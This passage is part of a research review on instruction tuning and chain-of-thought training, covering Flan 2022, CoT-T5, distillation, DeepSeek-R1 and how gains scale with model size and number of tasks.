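The reasoning data make up only about 1% of the mixture, but without them the model scored 7.0 and 9.5 points lower on the CoT tasks and 15.7 and 23.2 points lower on BBH with a chain of thought. BBH is the better test because the model did not train on it, whereas the nine training datasets include two of the five CoT tasks, GSM8K and StrategyQA, and explanations for a third, CommonsenseQA.

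The scores for direct answers on BBH also fell, by 8.0 and 9.3 points, so training on rationales seems to help even when the model does not write any.

The drop on BBH with a chain of thought probably overstates what the rationales contribute. Removing input inversion or source balancing caused a similar drop, so this score seems sensitive to almost any change in the mixture. The model tuned only on Flan 2021, which predates the reasoning data, also scored well above the model tuned on Flan 2022 without that data. The full collection beat the Flan 2021 model by 7.9 points zero-shot and 8.3 few-shot.

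### Reasoning compared with direct answers

Training on rationales improved chain-of-thought answers in the ablation, but these answers were not always better than direct ones. For the model tuned on all of Flan 2022, writing out the reasoning raised the zero-shot BBH score from 26.2 to 33.9 but lowered the few-shot score from 39.3 to 35.2.

Kim and colleagues got the opposite zero-shot result with the released Flan-T5 models. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 34.06 on BBH with a chain of thought and 37.14 without one. The 11-billion-parameter model scored 38.57 with a chain of thought and 40.99 without one. The models often skipped the reasoning even when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", so the researchers forced them to write at least eight tokens before the answer.

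The two studies nearly agree on the chain-of-thought score of the 3-billion-parameter model (33.9 and 34.06). They differ by 11 points on its direct answers, probably because they scored them differently. Kim and colleagues used rank classification for multiple-choice tasks, so every direct answer was in a valid format. If Longpre and colleagues let the model write its answer freely, some correct answers in the wrong format would have counted as errors. Their few-shot result supports this explanation, because adding solved examples, which show the expected format, raised the direct-answer score by 13 points. Some of the apparent benefit of zero-shot reasoning in their study may therefore be due to answer format.

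### The CoT Collection

Kim and colleagues thought that nine reasoning datasets were too few compared with the roughly 1,800 tasks that Flan-T5 had learned to answer directly. They selected 1,060 tasks from Flan 2022 and used OpenAI's Codex to generate 1.84 million rationales for them.

Kim and colleagues sorted the tasks into 26 families, such as multiple-choice questions, and wrote six to eight examples for each. Each example gave a question, the correct answer and a rationale, in that order. Codex received these examples followed by a new question with its answer, and wrote the rationale. They found that putting the answer before the rationale was crucial to the rationale's quality, probably because Codex then didn't have to solve the problem itself. They generated five rationales per question and discarded any that omitted the correct answer, repeated sentences or ran too long. They also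 excluded some types of task, such as sentiment analysis, because the rationales were short and uninformative.

The rationales are therefore justifications of known answers, and some bad ones got through the filter. In one published record, the task is to remove duplicate characters from a string. The rationale states that there are none and that the output will be the same as the input, but then gives the correct output, which is four characters shorter.

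Training Flan-T5 on this collection produced CoT-T5. The table shows zero-shot scores on BBH, here divided into 27 datasets.

| Model | With CoT | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-LM 3B | 26.68 | 26.96 | −0.28 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 34.06 | 37.14 | −3.08 |
| CoT-T5 3B | 38.40 | 36.18 | +2.22 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 38.57 | 40.99 | −2.42 |
| CoT-T5 11B | 42.20 | 42.56 | −0.36 |

After this training, chain-of-thought answers were better than direct ones at 3 billion parameters, but not at 11 billion.

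Kim and colleagues summarize the improvement as 4.34 points for the smaller model and 2.60 for the larger one, but the first figure compares only chain-of-thought scores, while the second compares averages of the chain-of-thought and direct scores. The larger model gained less than the smaller one on chain-of-thought scores alone (3.63 points against 4.34) but more on the averages (2.60 against 1.69).

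A user who wants the most accurate answers can pick whichever prompt works better for each model. With the better prompt for each, the extra training raised the score by 1.26 points at 3 billion parameters (from 37.14 to 38.40) and by 1.57 points at 11 billion (from 40.99 to 42.56).

The averages hide large differences between tasks. One BBH task describes people who swap objects and asks who ends up with which. With three objects, the larger CoT-T5 scored 41.8% with a chain of thought and 31.2% without one; guessing would score 33%. In another task, which asks the model to put three objects in order from a few clues, a chain of thought lowered its score from 75.0% to 55.4%. Written steps seem to have helped the model keep track of a changing situation, but in the ordering task its reasoning was apparently worse than its immediate answer.

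A second experiment gives clearer evidence that training on rationales improves direct answers. Kim and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter T0 and trained it on rationales for 163 of the tasks it had already learned. Its average on T0's 11 held-out datasets rose from 51.43% to 60.08% when it wrote out its reasoning, and to 59.67% when it answered directly, so nearly all of the gain remained without written reasoning at test time. The extra training may account for part of this, but a T5-LM trained only on the rationale data, with far fewer examples than T0, also beat T0 when answering directly (56.99%).

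The variety of tasks also mattered. In a test on BBH, 10,000 rationales spread over the 1,060 tasks worked better than 180,000 from the nine original datasets.

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for specialized tasks, using 64 labelled examples from each of four legal and medical datasets. Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters averaged 66.59% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 65.21% with both rationales and answers. CoT-T5 reached 68.96% with rationales. Sixty-four rationales seem too few to teach a model to reason, but enough to adapt one already trained on written reasoning. However, Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune CoT-T5 on answers alone, so its advantage may not depend on the new rationales.

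### Distilling reasoning into small models

Training on the CoT Collection is a form of distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on text generated by a larger one (the teacher). Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) tested a simpler version in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*. They prompted text-davinci-002 to solve training questions with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and kept the solutions that ended in the correct answer. They then fine-tuned small GPT-3 models on these solutions, one task at a time.

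The table shows accuracy for a student with 6.7 billion parameters. "Several rationales" means up to 64 different solutions for each MultiArith and SVAMP question and up to 8 for the other tasks.

| Task | Prompting only | Trained on answers | Trained on rationales | Several rationales | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 5.0 | 15.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 78.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 1.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 30.3 | 64.7 |
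| GSM8K | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 | – | 40.3 |
| Date understanding | 15.3 | 14.4 | 60.4 | 83.8 | 73.9 |
| Shuffled objects | 31.1 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 73.3 | 50.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 76.2 | 56.8 | – | 61.8 |
| StrategyQA | 51.1 | 65.2 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

Prompting the student to reason barely helped, as expected from the 2022 work on model size. Training on rationales helped a lot on tasks with clear intermediate steps, and the student outperformed its teacher on two of them. Training on answers alone worked better on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, where the main difficulty is knowing the relevant facts. The student did poorly on GSM8K with either method.

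Generating several solutions per question helped on every task where Ho and colleagues tried it. A question usually has more than one valid line of reasoning, and a student model that trains on only one learns to favour its wording. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) reports the same benefit on commonsense questions for students of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and calls it "paramount" to sample many rationales for each question.

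Keeping only solutions with correct answers does not guarantee sound reasoning. Ho and colleagues point out that this is mainly a problem for multiple-choice questions, where a teacher model can reach the right option through faulty reasoning.

Later work has questioned how much the content of the rationales matters. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) altered the rationales in the training data to test when they help, and cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can produce similar gains without full chains of thought. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study in which scrambling the order and structure of the reasoning did much more damage than changing details within the steps. Student models apparently learn the overall pattern of a solution more than its individual facts.

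### Reasoning learned from rewards

All these methods train a model to imitate a given rationale. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to reason without rationales to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, its pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

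For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags that separate the reasoning from the answer, but it did not assess the reasoning. The training method compares each solution with the others for the same question. If solution $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}.$$

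Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and each correct one earns a reward of 1 while each wrong one earns 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs a base model that succeeds occasionally.

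During training, the accuracy of this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of either. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the company added some training on written examples for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8%.

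DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
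| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o at mathematics but was well behind it on science and programming. At 32 billion parameters, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

These results showed that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve competition problems step by step after training on enough good solutions. A model was previously thought to need some 50 to 100 billion parameters to benefit from a chain of thought. The small models of 2022 did not benefit from a prompt alone, as the early experiments found, but this was largely because of how they had been trained. Distillation work in 2022 and 2023 had already suggested this, though with much lower scores on much easier problems.

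Model size still matters for learning from rewards. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models started to repeat themselves as their solutions grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model. However, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialized in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The base model's earlier training therefore also seems to matter.

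### How much reasoning a small student can use

Some teachers' reasoning may also be too complicated for a student model to learn from. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher model wrote short solutions, and the other wrote long ones in which it checked and revised its own steps. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

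| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |

Student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The same was true of four Llama models. The disadvantage of long reasoning was greater for small base models than for their instruction-tuned versions, and smaller for a student model that specialized in mathematics. Training on a mix of one long solution for every four short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 45.9, higher than with either type alone.

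Li and colleagues compared the students only with each other, not with the same models before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added that comparison, using the same code and data, and found that distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics. The table therefore mostly shows which kind of reasoning did less harm. The students were instruction-tuned models that could already solve many of the problems, and training on the new solutions may have disrupted abilities they already had. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not establish the exact cause.

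They then chose 15 BBH tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, so that the students had more to learn. Distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks when the two teachers differed in size and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. The smallest students showed signs of learning better from the simpler teacher on 8 of those 11 tasks but only 2 of the 10. These counts are rough, because each test had only about 100 questions and most results come from a single run. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, students of every size did as well or better with the more accurate one, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions to train on.

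These findings seem to conflict with DeepSeek's success with a 1.5-billion-parameter student. A likely reason is that DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many examples. When Li and colleagues used a distilled R1 model to teach the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only the 7,500 problems, the student averaged 33.5, worse than with any of the other teachers.

### What a step-by-step prompt adds now

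In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt roughly quadrupled text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, repeated the test on three models from 2024. One of them, Mathstral, was trained for mathematical reasoning, and the other two are general-purpose. For prompts with worked examples, the table gives the best score across prompts with 1 to 16 examples.

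| Model | Question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With examples from GSM8K | With examples the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The phrase still helped Llama a good deal, because Llama sometimes answered before reasoning. It added only 2.3 points for the other two, which usually wrote out their steps without a special prompt.

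Prompting with worked examples from the dataset, the standard method since 2022, lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style. The last column supports this, since examples in the model's own style did little or no harm. Developers who report only few-shot scores may therefore understate what their models can do.

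How the answer is extracted can affect the score more than the prompt does. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in GSM8K's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number separately.

The prompt now adds little, but the reasoning is still essential for mathematics. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared written reasoning with direct answers on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Reasoning added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, but no more than 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC's science questions. The gains in mathematics are much larger than those in the table because the models in the table's "question only" column could still write out their steps.

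Kurtulush's explanation is that a model can compute only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it as input for the next step. A single pass is enough for questions that require only recall or a short inference, so the extra text doesn't help. But Kurtulush acknowledges that the models may have seen some of the ARC questions in training, which would also explain why they did so well without written reasoning.

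*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* summarizes an analysis by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers and 20 datasets. They found that reasoning helps most on tasks that have a symbolic structure or require combining several parts, and that direct answers often do about as well on other tasks. The results from CoT-T5 and from Ho and colleagues' student models had a similar pattern, so this division has held for both small models from 2022 and much stronger ones.

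Reasoning models also improve more on some tasks than others. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without long reasoning. R1 leads by 40.6 points on AIME 2024 but by only 2.3 on MMLU, where V3 already scored 88.5. The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

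### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Higher accuracy does not show that rationales are faithful. The training loss rewards a model for producing the rationale and then the answer, and DeepSeek's method rewards mainly the answer, so a model could learn to write plausible steps while reaching the answer in some other way.

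Pushkin and colleagues give an example in which a correct calculation in a model's written reasoning evidently did not determine its final answer. The problem asks how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, and the correct answer is 15 litres. Llama 3.1 8B first answers 16, then works out the correct total of 15, but goes on calculating and ends by repeating 16.

*SCOTT* (2023) addresses the problem in distillation, where a teacher's rationales may not justify its answers and a student can learn to ignore its own rationale when it answers. The method makes the teacher favour words that become more plausible when it is given the correct answer, which ties the rationale more closely to that answer. A further training objective discourages the student from ignoring its rationale. The resulting students were about as accurate as others, but their answers depended more on their rationales,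 so correcting a rationale was more likely to improve the answer.

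## How the gains change with model size and number of tasks

The FLAN and T0 results differ on whether instruction tuning helps small models. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, on about 40 tasks. They tested the models on three kinds of task that were not in the tuning data: entailment, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Sanh and colleagues found this surprising because tuning had improved T0 at both 3 and 11 billion parameters.

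Later experiments have shown that small models also gain from instruction tuning, so the FLAN result does not hold generally, and the method is useful to more than just the developers of very large models. The two 2021 projects differed in many ways, and it is still unclear which difference caused the small FLAN models to get worse.

| | FLAN size experiment | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
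| Pre-training | Next-token prediction | Span corruption, then text continuation |
| Datasets used for tuning | About 40 | 39 |
| Prompts for the untuned model | OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts, at least in the main results | The same prompts as for the tuned model |
| Held-out tests | Entailment, commonsense, questions from memory | Entailment, coreference, sentence completion, word senses |
| Effect of tuning | Worse up to 8 billion parameters, better from 68 billion | Better at 3 and 11 billion |

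The table already rules out the number of tasks as the explanation, since both projects used about 40 datasets.

### Limited capacity

Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that learning 40 tasks might use all of a small model's capacity and leave none for new tasks. Under this explanation, a large model would have capacity left over and would also learn how to follow instructions.

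Later results are evidence against the idea that instruction tuning hurts small models by filling their capacity. If 40 tasks could fill a model with 8 billion parameters, hundreds more should harm a smaller model even more. But Longpre and colleagues found that T5-Base, which is about half the size of the smallest FLAN model, kept improving on MMLU as they increased the number of tuning tasks to more than 1,800.

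In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained encoder-decoder models with 0.4, 1.5 and 12 billion parameters on a mixture of unlabelled Chinese text and labelled tasks. On the unlabelled text, the validation loss fell steadily with size, from 1.9 to 1.5. On the labelled tasks, it was 0.19 for the smallest model, 0.17 for the middle one and 0.19 for the largest. The smallest model had therefore learned the tasks about as well as one 30 times its size, which suggests that labelled tasks need much less capacity than language modelling.

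The FLAN tuning run also used only about 246 million tokens, or 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the 137-billion-parameter model's pre-training data. So little text seems unlikely to use up the capacity of a model with billions of parameters. Another possible explanation is that the tuning disrupted abilities the small models already had, but this might also happen in a larger model.

### Architecture and pre-training

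One of the two explanations Sanh and colleagues proposed was that T5's span corruption is a much better form of pre-training than next-token prediction. In their architecture study, Wang, Roberts and colleagues tested this directly by tuning several kinds of model on the T0 data. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on T0's 11 held-out datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
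|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only, next-token prediction | 4.8 billion | 42.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 |
| Prefix model, text continuation | 4.8 billion | 41.8 | 54.0 | 12.2 |
| Encoder-decoder, text continuation | 11 billion | 41.7 | 45.8 | 4.1 |
| T5-LM, which becomes T0 | 11 billion | 43.2 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Guessing | | 41.7 | 41.7 | |

The decoder-only model in the first row is smaller than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model and had the same kind of pre-training, yet it gained 9 points on unseen tasks. Architecture and pre-training therefore can't explain why FLAN's small models got worse. They help explain why T0 gained so much, since T5-LM improved more than twice as much as the decoder-only model. T5-LM had also trained on about eight times as much text, but this seems to have mattered less, because an encoder-decoder that Wang, Roberts and colleagues pre-trained with span corruption on the smaller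 amount of text reached 60.6.

In the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, decoder-only models also gained from tuning on Flan 2022 at all five sizes, including the smallest, which had 150 million parameters. This is weaker evidence about unseen tasks because many of the tests, such as RTE, ANLI, ARC and GSM8K, use datasets that are also in the Flan data.

### Prompts, tests and scoring

Sanh and colleagues' other explanation was that their prompts varied more in length and creativity than FLAN's. But in their experiment, T0 improved a good deal with just one template per dataset. FLAN's data also seem to work on a small model of a different kind. When Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5-LM on Flan 2021 alone, it scored 41.4% on MMLU, well above guessing.

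In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) introduced the collection that later supplied most of the tasks in Flan 2022. It has 1,616 tasks, each with one written definition, averaging about 57 words. They tuned T5-LM on 757 of these tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks from other categories, using prompts that contained the definition and two solved examples. Tuning raised the 11-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 30.2 to 62.0. Varied wording for each task may help, but a model can improve a lot with only one definition per task.

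The prompts given to the untuned models are a more promising explanation. Wei, Bosma and colleagues tested their untuned model with prompts that OpenAI had written for GPT-3, which resemble ordinary text for the model to continue. Sanh and colleagues tested the untuned T5-LM with the same instructions as T0, and it scored barely above chance. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that the GPT-3 prompt beat the average T0 prompt on every task that had both, and that the advantage was largest for untuned decoder-only models. FLAN's small models therefore had a stronger baseline to beat than T0 did.

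Tuning helps less when the baseline is stronger, but it still helped in the architecture study. With GPT-3-style prompts on about 30 datasets, the 4.8-billion-parameter decoder-only model improved from 44.2 to 50.4. Some of that improvement comes from three datasets that were also in the tuning data.

The choice of test tasks probably matters too. FLAN's held-out tasks included choosing the best continuation of a text, where instruction tuning had helped little even at 137 billion parameters. They also included factual questions, which T0's held-out tasks did not. Training on other tasks can hurt a model's recall of facts. Aribandi and colleagues found that adding summarization data halved T5's score on questions answered from memory.

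T0's gain over T5-LM varied greatly with the test. On the tests Sanh and colleagues chose, T0 scored 19 points higher than T5-LM. On the 119 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, T0 scored 32.3 and T5-LM 30.2, while a program that copied the answer from one of the solved examples scored 28.5. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that T0 scored low because their instructions were too different in style from its training prompts. A separate experiment with their own 3-billion-parameter model supports this. A version tuned on prompts with one solved example and no definition scored 43.9 on prompts of that kind, but only 22.1 on prompts with a definition and no example.

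Whether tuning appears to help a small model thus depends on how closely the test prompts match the training prompts and how well the untuned model's prompts suit it. Training details may also have contributed. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that tuning with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly improved zero-shot scores. They also tuned on about 13 billion tokens, more than 50 times as many as FLAN. Nobody seems to have tuned FLAN's small models with T0's data and settings, which would be the most direct way to find the cause.

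### More tasks, at five model sizes

Wei, Bosma and colleagues also added tuning data for their largest model one cluster of tasks at a time, up to seven clusters. The average score on held-out tasks rose with each cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven.

Longpre and colleagues ran the experiment on a larger scale and varied model size too. They tuned each of the five sizes of T5-LM, from Small to XXL (11 billion parameters), on random sets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection. Their paper gives the whole collection as 1,873 tasks in one place and 1,836 in another. Every set included the eight held-in tasks, so the smallest set presumably contained nothing else.

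| | Held-in tasks | MMLU (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 200 tasks | Scores rise | Scores rise |
| Beyond about 200 tasks | Scores fall | Scores keep rising, except for T5-Small |
| Effect of model size | Larger models peak later and fall less | Every size above Small does best with all the tasks |

The falling held-in scores are the best evidence that tasks compete for capacity in a small model, but the scores could also fall because the model trains on fewer examples of each held-in task. If a run of fixed length samples every task equally, the eight held-in tasks make up 4% of the training examples when there are 200 tasks and 0.4% when there are 1,836.

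The capacity argument therefore fits the results for the smallest model, and perhaps results on tasks included in training, but not the larger models' performance on held-out tasks, which kept improving as training tasks were added. Longpre and colleagues concluded that even T5-Base may not have exhausted its capacity.

### What a log-linear trend implies

Longpre and colleagues describe the rise on MMLU as log-linear, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues use the same term for their own results. It means that each doubling of the number of tasks $n$ adds the same number of points $b$:

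$$\text{score}(n) = a + b \log_2 n.$$

Doubling the number of tasks from 8 to 16 helps as much as doubling it from 918 to 1,836, which requires 918 new tasks instead of 8.

Four scores from *Super-NaturalInstructions* give an idea of the rate.

| T5 model | Training tasks | ROUGE-L on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Large (770 million parameters) | 757 | 48.0 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 48.4 |
| 3 billion | 757 | 54.3 |
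| 11 billion | 757 | 62.0 |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, going from 128 to 757 tasks is 2.6 doublings and adds 5.9 points, so $b$ is about 2.3 points per doubling. At that rate, another 10 points would take 4.3 more doublings, or about 15,000 tasks in total. The whole collection has 1,616 tasks, including those in other languages.

Scores also rise roughly log-linearly with model size, by 6 to 8 points for each fourfold increase in parameters. In the first two rows, T5-Large with 757 tasks does about as well as a model almost four times its size with 128 tasks, so adding tasks can substitute for adding parameters.

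Extending these lines much further would be risky. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from pre-training loss. A linear trend fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases, and small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that an average can follow a smooth curve while individual tasks improve, level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to predict scores from earlier results instead of assuming a formula. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Neither study covers instruction tuning, but both give reason to doubt a straight line through the average of MMLU's 57 subjects or of 119 varied tasks.

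### Why task counts are unreliable

The number of tasks is hard to compare across papers because research groups define a task differently. Sanh and colleagues sorted T0's 62 datasets into 12 tasks, such as entailment and summarization. The first version of Natural Instructions made 61 tasks out of 9 datasets by treating steps such as writing a question and writing a wrong answer as separate tasks. Counted this way, T0's data could cover hundreds of tasks.

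Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the counts in their comparison of collections are estimates, and that their scaling result assumes all tasks count equally. In their own data, tasks do not count equally. Super-Natural Instructions added little to the MMLU score, yet it would supply roughly 85 of every 100 tasks chosen at random. Adding tasks at random therefore means adding mostly low-value tasks and a few high-value ones.

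A count of 1,800 tasks is not very informative without a description of the tasks. Longpre and colleagues warn that adding more may not bring further gains unless developers also pay attention to diversity and quality.

### Can more tasks replace a larger model?

Xu and colleagues made the boldest claim for adding tasks, arguing that model size matters much less once there are enough of them. They used 80 public Chinese datasets and over 1,000 labelled datasets from the production systems of their employer, the Chinese company Recurrent AI. The table shows zero-shot scores on production tasks that were not in the training data. For classification tasks, the number of examples is per class.

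| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples each | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples each | 800 tasks, 128 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 tasks and by 2.1 points with 800. Xu and colleagues calculate that the smallest model reaches a comparable score with a thirtieth of the training computation.

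Wang, Mishra and colleagues dispute this, because size still made a large difference in their tests with 757 tasks. The choice of test tasks may help explain the different results. Most of Recurrent AI's tasks fall into six types, and each type appears in both the training and the test data. One type has 268 training tasks and 77 test tasks. The test tasks are new, but they are probably much closer to the training tasks than those in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which held out whole categories.

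The scores in the last column are also near a ceiling. T5 models trained on labelled examples of ten production test tasks averaged 90.7 on them. The 12-billion-parameter model scores 89.4, which leaves little room to measure the benefit of its size.

When Xu and colleagues tested a model on the public datasets, adding production tasks improved results on some tasks, such as recognizing a speaker's intent, but did not steadily raise the overall average. They limit their conclusion to cases where the training and test tasks are similar. A company with one line of business may be in that situation, and it could save a lot of money by tuning a small model on many of its own tasks. The result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from a general-purpose assistant.

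### More examples per task

Adding tasks usually adds examples too. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues compared 80 tasks that had 1,280 examples per class with 800 tasks that had 128. The total number of examples was the same, but the 800 tasks gave a score 4.8 points higher for the smallest model, 3.0 for the middle one and 0.7 for the largest.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, the 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving at 64 examples per task. With 757 tasks, that comes to about 48,000 examples, a small fraction of the collection. Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that more examples lengthen training and can make the model overfit to its training tasks.

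This limit does not apply everywhere. In the *ZeroPrompt* results, the smallest model scored 12 points higher with 1,280 examples per class than with 128, even though it had 20 fewer tasks. The similarity between training and test tasks probably explains this too, since training on a task helps more when the test task is nearly the same.

Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used academic or company datasets with short answers. Developers now tune mainly on varied requests and long replies, where almost every example could count as its own task. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) proposes a method for picking the most informative instructions from a large pool. The researchers used it to choose sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 instructions for models of three sizes. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of open-ended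 replies, rose with each larger set at every model size, including 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B). These examples were carefully selected, though, and scores might level off sooner with a random sample.

### How much larger models gain

Larger instruction-tuned models nearly always score higher than smaller ones from the same family. This was true of T5 on the 119 unseen tasks and of the models in *ZeroPrompt*, where the lead was sometimes very small. Larger models would probably have scored higher without tuning too, so these results don't show that they benefit more from tuning.

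Measuring how the gains change with model size requires scores from before and after tuning at each size, which few studies report. The FLAN experiment does report them, and it found that tuning hurt performance in smaller models and improved it in larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' results from decoder-only models show the effect of size in more detail.

| Gain from tuning on Flan 2022 | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
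|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.8 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Few-shot | 3.9 | 8.8 | 16.5 | 18.4 | 15.7 |

The zero-shot gain from instruction tuning grows with model size up to about 2 billion parameters, then stays roughly level. Few-shot gains are smaller at every size, probably because the solved examples in the prompt already show the untuned model what kind of answer to give. Many of the tests use datasets from the Flan collection, so part of the gain may reflect how well a model learns tasks it was trained on.

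In other studies, larger models gained less. In *ZeroPrompt*, going from 100 to 800 tasks raised the smallest model's score by 16.8 points and the largest model's by 4.6. The benefit of ExT5's labelled pre-training also shrank with size, although Aribandi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each test task before scoring it. A gain in points depends on how much room the untuned model has to improve, so it is not surprising that the pattern varies between tests. The evidence does not support a general rule that larger models gain more.

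There is better evidence that tuning lets a small model match a much larger untuned one. T0 matched GPT-3 on most of its held-out datasets with a sixteenth of the parameters. On the 119 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, GPT-3 scored 45.0 with 175 billion parameters, while the tuned T5-Large scored 48.0 with 770 million. Both models received a definition and two solved examples, but T5-Large had been trained on hundreds of other tasks in the same format. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on different instructions, scored 52.1, less than the tuned 3-billion-parameter T5.

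ROUGE-L rewards answers worded like the references, which could have favoured T5. To check this, Wang, Mishra and colleagues asked people to compare the models' answers with the reference answers, and these judgements ranked the models in almost the same order as ROUGE-L. People judged the 11-billion-parameter model's answers at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. Even so, that model scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L, well below the 74.3 of a T5 model trained on 1,000 labelled examples of each test task.

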